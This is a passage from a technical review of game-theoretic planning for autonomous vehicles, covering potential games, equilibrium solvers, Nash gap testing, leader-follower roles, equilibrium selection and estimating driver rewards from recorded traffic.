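An update rule is a contraction if it brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. The rule then has exactly one resting point, and every start leads there. In the two-car example, the update rule is a contraction when *b* is below 1, meaning that a change by one driver causes a smaller change by the other. *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games* (2010) proves a condition of this kind for a general class of games, whether players update in turn or together. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*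 (2026) reports that without a contraction, updates may reach one of several equilibria, or may oscillate indefinitely even when only one equilibrium exists.

With more cars, the update schedule matters more. Suppose three drivers each choose 1 − 0.6 × (the sum of the other two drivers' choices). If all three start at 0 and update together, each driver's choice goes to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49, and the swings keep growing. If they take turns, their choices are 1, 0.4 and 0.16 after the first round and 0.66, 0.51 and 0.30 after the second, and they approach the equilibrium, where each driver chooses about 0.45. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) finds a similar effect in games with random disturbances. As the disturbances grow, the order in which players update can determine whether plans near the equilibrium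 move towards it or away from it.

Dense traffic seldom produces weak reactions, so many researchers rely on a different property. A game is a potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a driver's own cost whenever that driver alone changes plan. For the two cars, the potential is

*Φ* = (*u*₁ − 1)²/2 + (*u*₂ − 1)²/2 + *b u*₁*u*₂

The interaction appears once in *Φ*, although it is part of both drivers' costs. When driver 1 changes *u*₁, *Φ* and driver 1's cost change by the same amount, because the terms containing *u*₁ are the same in both. *Φ* therefore never rises when the drivers take turns playing best responses. With *b* = 1.5 and negative values allowed, *Φ* has no lower bound, which is why the iterations diverged. With negative values forbidden, *Φ* reaches its minimum of 0.5 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the even split it is 0.6.

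Even if every best response lowers the potential, the process may never end, as with the halving steps towards 2/3. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2022) therefore looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no driver can gain more than a chosen small amount by changing their own action, and proves that best responses reach one. A solver can also minimise the potential directly. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) has two cars with a short list of accelerations for each, so it checks every pair and selects the one with the lowest potential.

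However, each pair of drivers must affect each other equally. Drivers can still differ in caution. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) gives each driver a personal weight on a shared safety penalty. Dividing a driver's whole objective by that weight leaves their choices unchanged and makes the safety term equal for everyone. This doesn't work when only one driver has a safety term, as in the intersection game of Khakpour and colleagues, where only the follower is penalized when the gap to the leader is too short.

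In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a potential function that matches changes in each driver's cost only to within an error *α*. When drivers follow plans that minimise this function, none can reduce their own cost by more than *α* by changing only their own plan. The size of *α* depends on how asymmetric, strong and long-lasting the interactions are. They also prove that when the interactions are symmetric, the total cost of these plans is at most twice the lowest possible total. The factor of two arises because the total counts each conflict twice, once for each driver, while the potential counts it once.

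### Searching through lanes and gaps

*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Käfer, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) applies iterated best response to highway driving, where drivers choose lanes as well as speeds. Lane choice is difficult for gradient-based methods because lanes are discrete.

On a driver's turn, the other cars' paths are fixed, so the program can mark every free stretch of road in each lane at each time step. It then links each stretch to those the car could reach 0.3 seconds later in the same or a neighbouring lane. A plan is a route through this network, with an exact position and speed within each stretch. The program penalises acceleration, braking, lane changes, and departures from the driver's preferred speed or lane. Each stretch, with its range of speeds, is a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This makes it easy to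 find the best positions and speeds for a chosen sequence of stretches.

Choosing the sequence is hard, and no known method does it quickly in every case. Käfer and colleagues therefore solve an easier problem in which a route may split, for example sending 60% of the car through one gap and 40% through another. If the best solution to the easier problem does not split the route, it is also the true best response. They report that the easier problem matched the original very closely in all their simulations, but they cannot guarantee this.

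Each driver's cost in this game covers only their own trip, and the cars affect one another only through the safety rules, so the sum of the costs is a potential. In 100 random four-car scenarios, this sum fell in every round. In a larger test, two cars merged from an ending lane into a three-lane highway with four other cars. The plans settled after two rounds, but computing them took 297 seconds on a laptop for about nine seconds of driving. Käfer and colleagues note that the result can depend on the starting plans and the order of turns.

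The theorem on approximate best responses states that if each update leaves its driver at most *ε* to gain by changing plan, then in the long run no driver can gain more than *ε* this way. The proof does not account for inexact updates that raise the potential, and the two-car game with *b* = 0.5 shows that the bound can fail. Suppose every update misses the best response by 0.1, too high in one round and too low in the next. Each miss leaves its driver 0.005 to gain, so *ε* = 0.005. The plans can then alternate between about (0.79, 0.71) and (0.55, 0.63), and at the end of each round driver 1 could gain 0.0098, almost twice the bound.

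The fix is for drivers to keep their old plan unless the new one improves their objective by some minimum amount. Every accepted change lowers the potential by at least that amount, so the changes must eventually stop. At that point nobody can gain more than *ε* plus that minimum. The guarantee still requires a limit on *ε*, which Käfer and colleagues say is generally difficult to verify.

### Solving everyone's conditions at once

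Schwarting and colleagues chose not to compute best responses in turn because they considered the number of rounds a risk for a car that has to plan as it drives. The number can be small, however. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which only reweights ready-made candidate paths, averaged 1.33 rounds in stationary traffic and 2.22 in left turns. The six-car merge also took only two rounds, so its computing time was spent on the individual best responses.

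Their alternative replaces each driver's optimisation by the conditions that an optimal plan has to satisfy, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Without limits on the plan, the condition is that the slope of the cost is zero. For the two cars, that gives two equations:

*u*₁ − 1 + *b u*₂ = 0 and *u*₂ − 1 + *b u*₁ = 0

Solving the two best-response equations together gives *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 1/(1 + *b*) in a single step. With *b* = 1.5, this is the even split at 0.4, which the players could not reach by taking turns.

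At a limit, a driver's slope may be non-zero, provided that the cost could fall only by crossing the limit. At (1, 0) with *b* = 1.5, driver 2's slope is 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so pressing less would lower the cost, but *u*₂ cannot go below 0. The Lagrange multiplier for this limit equals the slope, 0.5, and the multiplier for any limit the plan does not touch is zero. For real cars, the conditions also include the equations of motion at every time step and the rules for keeping the cars apart.

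Schwarting and colleagues combine all the drivers' conditions into one problem and pass it to a general-purpose optimiser. Other solvers use versions of Newton's method, which replaces curved equations with straight-line approximations near the current guess, solves those, and repeats from the solution. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found that their Newton-based solver, ALGAMES, was three times faster on a three-car ramp merge than a leading solver that works backward in time.

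A zero slope does not guarantee a minimum, because the slope is also zero at a maximum. Suppose a driver is due to reach a crossing point at the same moment as another car, whose plan is fixed. Shifting position by *d* metres adds *d*²/2 to the driver's cost, and the conflict adds 100 × exp(−*d*²/18), which has the same shape as the conflict term of Khakpour and colleagues. At *d* = 0, both terms have zero slope, so the plan that leads straight into the other car satisfies the condition, with a cost of 100. A shift of 6.6 metres either way lowers the cost to about 31.

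*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) adds a curvature test to guard against such answers. The test checks that each driver's cost curves upward in every direction that the limits leave open. The solver can do this with little computation by factorising a matrix it already uses and counting the positive and negative signs in the result.

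Their companion paper, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026), measures how this problem grows with traffic, using 100 random highway merges for each group size from two to eight cars. With more cars, the solver converged less often, and fewer of the converged answers passed the curvature test for every driver. A correction that pushes the solver away from false answers made it converge slightly less often but produced more true local optima. Even an answer that passes this test is only the best among similar plans, so a driver who is set to pass behind another car may do better by passing well ahead of it.

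### Approximating the game and working backward

In a linear-quadratic game, the cars' motion depends linearly on their controls, and the costs contain only squares, products of two variables, and linear or constant terms. The two-car example is a linear-quadratic game with one time step. Such games are easy to solve because the derivatives of the costs are linear, so the best responses come from a set of linear equations.

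When the game has many time steps, the solver works backward from the last one. At that step, only the immediate and final costs remain, and solving all the drivers' equations together gives each driver a rule that turns the cars' positions and speeds into a control. Substituting these rules into the costs gives the value to each driver of reaching the last step in any given state. The solver includes that value in the cost one step earlier and repeats the calculation until it reaches the present, which produces a set of feedback rules.

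Real driving games are not linear-quadratic, but near any particular set of paths they almost are. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*, use this in a loop:

1. Simulate the cars under their current rules.
2. Approximate the motion and costs around the resulting paths by a linear-quadratic game.
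3. Solve that game backward in time.
4. Move part of the way from the old rules towards the new ones, and repeat.

Taking the full step often made the method diverge, because the approximation no longer held at the new paths. A small fixed step, such as 1% of the full correction, usually worked. In one test, three people had to swap places in a narrow corridor, and the researchers started the solver from 500 random guesses. Six runs did not converge, five ended in odd solutions in which people came within half a metre of one another, and the rest fell into three sensible patterns that differed in who made room.

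Khakpour and colleagues adapted this method to their intersection game. They try half of the correction, then a quarter, and so on down to 1/32. They accept the largest fraction that does not raise the sum of all the drivers' costs or make the paths change much more than before. If none qualifies, they make the corrections more cautious and solve again. They cap the controls at each car's limits. The solver stops once the paths and the total cost have hardly changed for three iterations in a row.

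The rule about total cost is questionable. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had rejected such checks because the drivers' costs can conflict. In the two-car game with *b* = 0.5, the total cost is 0.50 when both drivers choose 0.5, but 0.56 at the equilibrium of 2/3. A solver that starts at 0.5 and allows no rise in the total cannot move straight to the equilibrium. This may be why some runs stalled, although Khakpour and colleagues do not test that explanation.

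Working backward can fail even when an equilibrium exists. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) ran the backward calculation on thousands of random games to see whether the rules would settle as the horizon grew. In some games the rules never stopped oscillating, even though another method found an equilibrium. This happened more often in games that needed more numbers to describe the state.

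### Testing the answer with the Nash gap

When the loop settles, the rules are an exact equilibrium of the last approximation. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues warn that these rules may not be an equilibrium of the original game, because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one driver's controls affect another's cost. *Multi-Robot Coordination via Stochastic Dynamic Games with Strategic Decentralized Sparse Estimation* (2026) notes that where everyone sees the full state, such solutions approximately satisfy the zero-slope conditions for a feedback equilibrium, but the crossing example showed that meeting those conditions does not guarantee an equilibrium.

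The Nash gap tests the definition of an equilibrium directly:

Nash gap = (driver's cost in the solution − lowest cost the driver could reach alone) / driver's cost in the solution

"Alone" means that everyone else's plan stays fixed. In the crossing example, the driver could cut a cost of 100 to about 31, so the gap is 69%. In the two-car table with *b* = 0.5, the gap shrinks quickly. After four turns the drivers are at 0.75 and 0.625, and moving to 0.6875 would cut driver 1's cost by only 0.7%.

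Khakpour and colleagues applied this test to cases not used for calibration. For each driver, they held the other drivers' controls fixed and ran a separate optimiser on that driver's plan, starting from the solution and from two altered versions of it. In the converged solutions, 93 to 94% of drivers could not reduce their cost by more than 1%, and the median possible reduction was below one part in a million. Across all runs, including those that had not converged, the share was 86 to 89%. They also tested plans from a version of the model in which each driver treats the others' paths as fixed predictions. Only 58 to 60% of drivers in those plans met the 1% threshold.

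These figures support the solver, with some reservations. A solution is an equilibrium only if every player passes. If each player in a four-car case passed independently 93.5% of the time, all four would pass in about 76% of cases. The optimiser also searches near its starting points, so it can miss a very different plan that would be much better for the driver. Because the test holds the other drivers' controls fixed, it checks for an open-loop equilibrium, whereas the solver computes a feedback equilibrium.

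The 1% threshold is relative to a driver's total cost, so it can miss a poor response to another car if staying in lane and keeping up speed account for most of that cost. A small gap is also not evidence that people drive as the model predicts, because the test uses the model's own costs.

### How long the calculation takes

When only each car's route was known, Khakpour and colleagues needed a median of 2.1 seconds per case on a single processor thread. The time rose steeply with the number of cars:

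| Vehicles in the case | Computation time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s |
| 2 | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 5.2 s |
| 4 | 10.4 s |

The slowest tenth of cases took more than 17.6 seconds. Of the 96 vehicles in these cases, 79 were in runs that converged, 11 in runs that stalled and 6 in runs that reached the limit of 100 iterations. When the solver was also given where each car would end up, it planned 15 seconds ahead rather than over a shorter horizon, and the median time rose to 7.4 seconds.

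This is fast enough for traffic simulation, since a typical case ran in about a quarter of the time it simulated. The version with fixed predictions was somewhat faster, at 1.4 seconds. SUMO, a widely used simulator that moves cars by rules, took 0.7 seconds.

A car that replans several times a second cannot wait two seconds for a solution. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues solved a crossing with two cars and a pedestrian in under a quarter of a second. On a small robot moving around two people, their solver started from its previous solution each time and took less than 50 milliseconds. Zhang and Tsiotras report an average of 120 milliseconds for a planner that raced miniature cars. These times cannot be used to rank the methods, because the games, cost functions and computers differed. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and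 Liu, 2026) saves time by spreading the solver's iterations over successive planning steps.

Dai, Xu and colleagues at Ford dropped the equilibrium condition instead. In *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020), they first computed equilibria by best responses, but objected that this took heavy computation and assumed too much rationality in drivers. In their replacement, each driver looks a short way ahead, anticipates the others and optimises almost alone. The two methods produced similar merging and yielding when two cars met an unexpected barrier on a two-lane highway. But a test with only two cars involves little of the interaction that makes equilibria hard to compute.

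## Who goes first: the order of moves and the choice among equilibria

A solver can find a correct equilibrium and still be wrong about which driver goes first. The two-action merge, for example, has one equilibrium in which the merging driver goes first and another in which the other driver does. A modeller who wants a single prediction can have one driver choose before the other, as in a leader-follower game, or keep the choices simultaneous and add a way to select between the equilibria.

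### What the leader gains

In the merge game, the leader always gets the equilibrium they prefer. Both drivers would therefore like to lead, and nothing in the rewards determines who does. If each driver settles on a role privately, there are four possible results:

| Merging driver acts as | Through driver acts as | Result | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Follower | Merging driver goes first | 2, 0 |
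| Follower | Leader | Through driver goes first | 0, 2 |
| Leader | Leader | Both go | −10, −10 |
| Follower | Follower | Both wait | −1, −1 |

Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, call it a "conflict" when both drivers take the same role. They simulated a lane change between two cars that start roughly side by side, and scored failed runs at 10 seconds, the time limit. The average was 4.9 seconds when both programs treated the lane-keeping car as the leader, and 6.3 seconds when both treated the lane-changing car as the leader. With two leaders it was 9.9 seconds, and with two followers it was 10, so cars that took the same role almost never finished safely.

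*Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* repeats the comparison with one-tenth-scale automated cars at a crossing. A leader and a follower crossed one after the other, two followers both stopped, and two leaders collided. The cars must also have overlapped in the paper's earlier simulation of two leaders, because the minimum distance between their centres is listed as 2.3 centimetres, far less than the width of such a car. The paper describes that simulation as safe because one car gave way.

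The same cars also played a simultaneous game. When they started equally far from the crossing, both stopped and stayed there. When one started just 20 centimetres closer, they crossed one after the other. The paper attributes the standstill to the symmetry of the costs, but the way the program breaks ties could also cause it. When several pairs of actions score equally well, the program keeps the first one it checked. If each car runs this program and tries its own gentlest action first, each will select the equilibrium in which it waits and the other goes.

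### Treating the human as a follower

In some planners, the self-driving car is always the leader. Fisac and colleagues object that this requires the human to see, or predict exactly, the car's planned path and then make room for it. A driver can guess where a neighbouring car will be in half a second, but cannot see its plan for the next five seconds and so has no reason to make way in advance.

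In a simulation of a two-lane highway, a self-driving car started in the right lane behind a human driver, played by another program, and had to overtake and merge in front. One version of the car's planner estimated how each small change to the car's path would change the human's best response, and took that influence into account when choosing the path. With this version, the car began to merge before it had passed the human, and the two collided. When the planner left out the influence term and used iterated best response, the car overtook first and merged safely.

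In another test, the human's car held a steady 24 m/s while a self-driving car with a two-second planning horizon tried to overtake it. At every step, the planner predicted that the human would accelerate hard to make room. This never happened, and the self-driving car had to brake abruptly and stay behind. These few constructed cases involved no real driver, but they show how a self-driving car can get into trouble by relying on a response that the human doesn't make.

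Fisac and colleagues kept the leader-follower game, but in their planner the car leads for only half a second at a time. The simulated human sees the car's current action, responds to it, and can respond differently at the next step. Over a five-second horizon, the human has ten chances to react, and the car's plan cannot rely on a concession the human has not yet made. The planner also allows for suboptimal human responses. When the researchers reduced its confidence in the human model far enough, the car stopped trying to overtake.

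Drivers react with a delay, so even half a second may be too generous. Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, therefore assume that the follower cannot see the leader's current action and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. In the merge game, the worst result of going is −10 and the worst result of waiting is −1, so the follower waits. The leader anticipates this and goes. The outcome is the same as in an ordinary leader-follower game, but the follower doesn't need to know the leader's plan.

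The leader still has to predict the follower correctly. Yoo and Langari concede that their model cannot guarantee the followers' best responses, because drivers do not share their rewards. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a review, also describes the follower model as the main burden of this approach, because that model has to represent the other driver's intentions, rewards and reaction delay.

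### What recorded traffic shows about the order of moves

If two drivers act simultaneously, we might expect both to change speed at about the same time, whereas if one leads, the other should change speed later. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, looked for these patterns in six sets of recorded trajectories. Three cover German highways (highD), intersections (inD) and roundabouts (rounD), and the others (INTERACTION, Waymo Open Motion and nuPlan) cover a wider mix of roads. They extracted 11,879 interactions, of which 53% were car-following, 28% were merging, and 19% were crossing or otherwise conflicting paths.

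Two cars counted as interacting only if they were heading for the same space at about the same time and at least one changed speed much more than it normally did with no other car involved. For merging and conflicting paths, the cars also had to reach the shared space within a second of each other.

A driver is taken to begin reacting at the first moment when their actual speed differs from a reference speed by more than 0.3 m/s and continues to do so for at least 400 milliseconds. The reference speed is computed for that driver's route and includes any slowing for curves and stop lines. An event is concurrent if the two drivers' speed changes all begin within 400 milliseconds of one another, one-sided if only one driver changes speed, and sequential otherwise.

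The results for merges were as follows:

| Dataset | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Sequential merges with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 59% | 37% | 87% |
| highD | 63 | 44% | 48% | 97% |
| inD | 92 | 54% | 45% | 81% |
| rounD | 258 | 51% | 45% | 96% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52% | 41% | 81% |
| nuPlan | 662 | 58% | 34% | 92% |

Across all datasets and types of interaction, concurrent changes made up 34 to 59% of events and sequential ones 34 to 55%. One-sided events never exceeded 13%. Roundabout conflicts had the lowest concurrent share, 34%, and 53% of them were sequential. This variation counts against assuming the same order of moves in every situation.

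Once one driver had changed first, the order was stable in 80 to 100% of sequential events, which fits a game with a lasting leader. However, an order that reverses once still counts as stable, and the median event lasts only 2 to 3.5 seconds, which leaves little time for a second reversal. The 100% figure comes from car-following in inD, where there were only 12 events in total.

Li, Nie and colleagues then asked whether a change by one driver brought about a change by the other. They analyzed each pair by direction, from a source driver to a target driver. They define a response as a new, sustained change by the target that begins within two seconds of the source's change and stands out from the target's earlier speed variations. If the target had already begun to change before the source did, they call the direction "preactive". They found responses in about 41% of the directions they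 could assess, ranging from 27% in the Waymo data to 48% in highD.

The other 59% are all preactive, because the calculation leaves out directions in which the target never responded or the recording ended too early. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often drivers ignored each other. The definitions also imply that each pair can count in both directions. If one driver acts and the other clearly responds, the direction from the first to the second is a response, but the reverse is preactive because the first driver had already changed. Even in traffic made up entirely of leaders and followers, only 50% of directions would then be responses, so 41% is weak evidence against leader-follower behaviour.

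About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds, the same window that defines concurrent changes. Drivers usually need longer than that to notice an unexpected change in another car's speed and act on it. Many of these responses may therefore have been anticipatory, or reactions to something both drivers had seen.

Even perfect timing data could not show whether drivers are playing a leader-follower game or a simultaneous one. Suppose a merging driver speeds up at once and the through driver eases off a second later. The through driver may be a follower reacting to a leader. Or both drivers may have chosen complete plans at the start, with the through driver planning to ease off late because nobody needed the gap sooner. A follower who reacts to a turn signal may also slow down just as the leader speeds up, and the event will look simultaneous because the method measures speed but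 not signals or glances. Two drivers may even brake together for a queue ahead without responding to each other.

The first driver to change speed may still pass second, as when a through driver slows early to open a gap. Li, Nie and colleagues themselves caution that the timing of visible behaviour does not establish what drivers know, what they want, or whether they are at an equilibrium.

### One equilibrium for each passing order

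The number of equilibria grows quickly with the number of cars. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) counted them in a simulation of agents crossing an open space. They ran the same solver from many random starting guesses and grouped the solutions by the agents' paths. With two agents, they found two groups, one for each agent going first. Whichever agent went first did slightly better, so neither equilibrium was better for both.

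With three agents there were eight groups. Six were the orders in which three agents can pass one after another (3 × 2 × 1). In the other two, the three agents circled one another, clockwise or anticlockwise, and these had the lowest costs for everyone. Cars at a junction can't usually circle like this, so only the passing orders would remain. Five cars that all need the same space could pass in 120 different orders, though not all of these are necessarily equilibria.

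A solver returns only one of these solutions. Khakpour and colleagues note that the passing order in their intersection game depends on the starting guess and the drivers' parameters. They consider any equilibrium near the starting guess sufficient for a traffic simulator, which is reasonable because one program moves all the cars according to the same solution. A self-driving car, however, controls only itself, and the human driver in the other car has not seen its solution.

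*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) presents a planner that needs no starting guess and finds passing orders that local solvers often miss. At a simulated crossing, a setting in the cost function determines which robot goes first. The choice is therefore deliberate, but it determines only which equilibrium the program will follow.

### When the car and the human expect different orders

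A mismatch in expectations has the same effect as a mismatch in roles. If the car's software selects the equilibrium in which the car goes first and the human also expects to go first, both go. If each expects the other to go first, both wait. In both cases, each side's plan is a best response to what it expects the other to do, so checking the car's plan for a Nash gap would not reveal the problem.

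Geary and colleagues studied such mismatches with 11 people, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated car next to an automated one. They told the participants to drive either "as if in a rush" or "considerately", and randomly set the automated car to be aggressive or accommodating. The automated car got through first when the person was considerate, but the two crashed when the person rushed and the automated car was aggressive. They could not end up waiting for each other, because the automated car changed its behaviour only if the person pulled ahead.

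In a follow-up, the same people were told that the automated car would be more or less aggressive, or more or less passive, than they were. Although the car was equally accommodating every time, people who believed it was more aggressive merged behind it, and those who believed the opposite merged in front. The experiment was small, with four trials per person, and crashing a keyboard-controlled car at about 5 m/s had no real consequences. But it suggests that a game with correct rewards can predict the wrong outcome if it omits what the human believes about the car.

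Concern for the other driver does not solve the problem either. Geary and colleagues put a weight *α* on the other driver's reward and 1 − *α* on the driver's own. In their lane change, the two drivers gain equally from going first, so a driver with *α* below 0.5 prefers to go and one with *α* above 0.5 prefers to let the other go. They clash when both prefer to go or both prefer to wait, which happens in half of all pairs if the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A modified formula that also includes the other driver's weight reduces the share of pairs that clash to 39%, but each driver must know the other's weight.

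### Letting traffic rules decide

Traffic rules exist partly to give everyone the same expectation. Li, Yao and colleagues use them to assign the leader in each pair of cars at an intersection without lights or signs, in this order:

1. If both cars are already in the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. If at most one has entered, the one closer to the entrance, or already past it, leads.
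3. If they are level and come from adjacent roads, the car on the right leads.
4. If that does not decide it, a car going straight leads one that is turning.

These rules fail when four cars arrive from four directions at the same moment. Each has another car on its right, so every car must give way and nobody can go. Human drivers get stuck in the same way, and usually someone waves or creeps forward. Distances can also mislead when two cars are almost level. If each car's sensors put it slightly ahead, both will take the lead.

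People also break rules, and how much that matters depends on the collision penalty. Suppose the rule gives the self-driving car priority in the merge game, and 5% of human drivers go anyway. With a penalty of 10, the car does better by going as long as the human goes less than 23% of the time, so it can rely on the rule. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is about 3%, and the car should wait despite having priority.

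At a highway ramp, the law usually gives priority to the through driver. If the law alone decides between the equilibria, the merging car waits, and in dense traffic it can get stuck on the ramp. Human drivers often manage to merge because a through driver lets them in despite having priority, but choosing the equilibrium by law alone excludes this outcome.

Two automated cars could instead use a shared procedure to choose an equilibrium. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) proposes one for deadlocks between automated vehicles in tight spaces. The procedure assumes that each vehicle knows the other's destination, and a human driver would not run it.

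### Inferring the order from motion

A car can also watch the human and work out which equilibrium they are following. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Solve the game from 50 random starting guesses to obtain a collection of equilibria.
2. Use each equilibrium to predict where everyone will be a tenth of a second later.
3. Compare the predictions with what happens, and give more weight to the equilibria that predicted it well.
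4. Follow the car's part of the equilibrium with the most weight, then repeat from the second step.

In 100 simulated three-agent encounters, this method lowered the costs of all three agents compared with a robot that chose an equilibrium at random and kept to it. It also gave better predictions for the middle of the encounter, when the agents were deciding who would pass first. However, a random choice is an easy baseline to beat, and the simulated humans always followed one of the game's equilibria. The method also assumes that the humans have already agreed among themselves, and it cannot infer an equilibrium that none of the starting guesses produced.

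Watching the other driver also takes time, and a merge may be too short to allow it. Suppose a through driver will either hold speed or yield by slowing at 1 m/s², and the car's software initially assigns each a probability of 50%. After one second, the two predicted positions are only half a metre apart. If drivers' actual positions vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of half a metre, seeing the driver exactly where slowing would put them raises the probability of yielding to only 62%. After two seconds, the predicted positions are two metres apart, and the same calculation makes yielding almost certain. But the median interaction in the recordings of Li, Nie and colleagues lasted only two to three and a half seconds.

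Computing time is another limit. With three agents, updating one equilibrium took just under 2 milliseconds. With five agents and 150 starting guesses, updating them all took 19.7 seconds, though the average fell to 3.2 seconds as the program merged duplicates and dropped unlikely candidates.

### Keeping several outcomes open

Until the human's choice is clear, the car can take actions that suit either outcome. The merge game shows when this is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability that the through driver goes, and suppose the merging car can delay its decision, at a cost *c*, until it sees what the driver does. It then waits and earns 0 if the driver goes, or goes and earns 2 if the driver waits:

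- deciding later: 2(1 − *q*) − *c*
- going now: 2 − 12*q*
- waiting now: *q* − 1

If *q* is 50%, these come to 1 − *c*, −4 and −0.5. Delaying is the best choice as long as *c* is less than 1.5.

Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, apply this idea to whole trajectories. In their main example, a car approaches a jaywalking pedestrian who may continue across the road or turn back. The car computes one plan for each possibility, but its controls must be identical in all the plans up to a branching time, when it expects to know the pedestrian's intention. Its objective is the average cost of the plans, weighted by how likely each intention is:

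expected cost = Σ *b*(*θ*) × *J*(*θ*), summed over the intentions *θ*

Here *b*(*θ*) is the probability of intention *θ*, and *J*(*θ*) is the car's cost if *θ* is the true intention. In each plan, the pedestrian's path is a best response to the car's path, so the set of plans is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

The later the branching time, the more cautious the car. If the car branches immediately, it can plan for the likelier intention and ignore the other, which puts it on a collision course half the time if both are equally likely. If it branches only at the end of the horizon, it needs a single path that is safe for both intentions, so it treats both sides of the road as blocked and brakes hard. With a branching time in between, it can move forward slowly and still be able to pass on either side.

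The method assumes that the car knows or can estimate the branching time, and that all doubt disappears at that moment. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) relaxes this by letting different agents' intentions become clear at different times. In 100 simulated encounters, this raised the success rate from 66% to 94%.

Contingency games also represent uncertainty about what the human wants, but two equilibria of the same game may differ only in what the drivers expect each other to do. A modeller can approximate this difference in expectations by treating a driver who will yield and one who will insist as having different aims. But the calculation assumes that only the car is uncertain. If the human is also waiting to see what the car does, the car's slow approach may look like yielding and prompt the human to go, or both may hold back and learn nothing from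 each other.

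## Estimating the rewards from recorded driving

Researchers can't directly observe how much a driver minds braking hard or passing close to another car, so they estimate it from recorded traffic. The estimates depend on both the game and what the cameras captured.

### What the recordings contain

| Recordings | How researchers collected them | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Fixed cameras on tall buildings beside US roads | None |
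| highD, inD, rounD, INTERACTION, CitySim | Mostly drones hovering over highways, intersections and roundabouts | None identified |
| Waymo Open Motion, nuPlan | Sensors on the companies' own test cars | The recording car, though in nuPlan a person drove it |
| TGSIM | Helicopters and roadside cameras | Several levels of automation |

NGSIM is the oldest of these and is still widely used. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Lv and Wu, 2020) uses its recordings of US Highway 101, which cover about 640 metres of road with five main lanes, an on-ramp and an off-ramp. The data give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles, recorded ten times a second.

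Huang and colleagues describe the original tracks as full of noise. Even small errors matter, because a driver's reward depends on acceleration, which researchers must calculate from positions. If one recorded position is 10 centimetres too far forward, the car seems to go 1 m/s too fast for a tenth of a second and then 1 m/s too slow. This 2 m/s drop looks like braking at 20 m/s², more than three times the hardest braking that Khakpour and colleagues allow in their intersection game.

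Smoothing removes such spikes, but it can also remove real jolts. Huang and colleagues found the raw motion too jerky to compare with their model's smooth paths, so they smoothed the tracks and then replaced each five-second piece with a polynomial curve that had the same start and end conditions. Their estimated comfort weights therefore partly reflect the shape of the curve they chose.

Drones see a whole junction from above, so cars rarely hide one another, but a single flight covers only a short stretch of road. Geiger and Straehle (2020), in *Learning game-theoretic models of multiagent trajectories using implicit layers*, published about four hours of drone recordings of a 600-metre highway section with an entry lane, containing around 12,000 car trajectories. They looked for merges between two cars with no other traffic close enough to interfere, and found 23 in these recordings and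 another 25 in the highD recordings of a section with an on-ramp.

Test cars record many more places, but their sensors can lose track of a vehicle behind a truck. Nearby drivers may also behave differently around a car visibly covered in sensors.

TGSIM was made to record people driving among automated vehicles. *Charging While Driving Lanes* (2025) describes how one helicopter hovered over a Chicago highway, others followed automated vehicles over longer distances, and overlapping cameras filmed two sites in Washington, D.C. The automated vehicles ranged from Level 1, which assists with either steering or speed, to Level 3, which drives itself in limited conditions while a person stands by to take over.

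The Level 3 vehicles drove in the Foggy Bottom neighbourhood, near George Washington University. Khakpour and colleagues calibrated their game on the Foggy Bottom recordings and treated every vehicle as human-driven. If their sample includes any of the Level 3 vehicles, some of the drivers they modelled as human were automated systems.

None of these datasets records what drivers intended, and views from above miss nods, waves and eye contact. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that an automated vehicle on the road has the same problem and must infer intentions from motion, context and traffic rules. Three of the four intersections that Khakpour and colleagues studied in the Foggy Bottom data have traffic lights, but the data don't include their timing, so a driver waiting at a red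 light could look very patient. To avoid this, the researchers gave every model information about which movements the recordings showed to be permitted.

### Inferring one driver's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward that explains what a person did, but many rewards can explain the same path. For example, a driver who slows down may dislike being close to other cars or may prefer a low speed. People also don't always choose the best plan, so a method that requires perfect choices would fail on real recordings.

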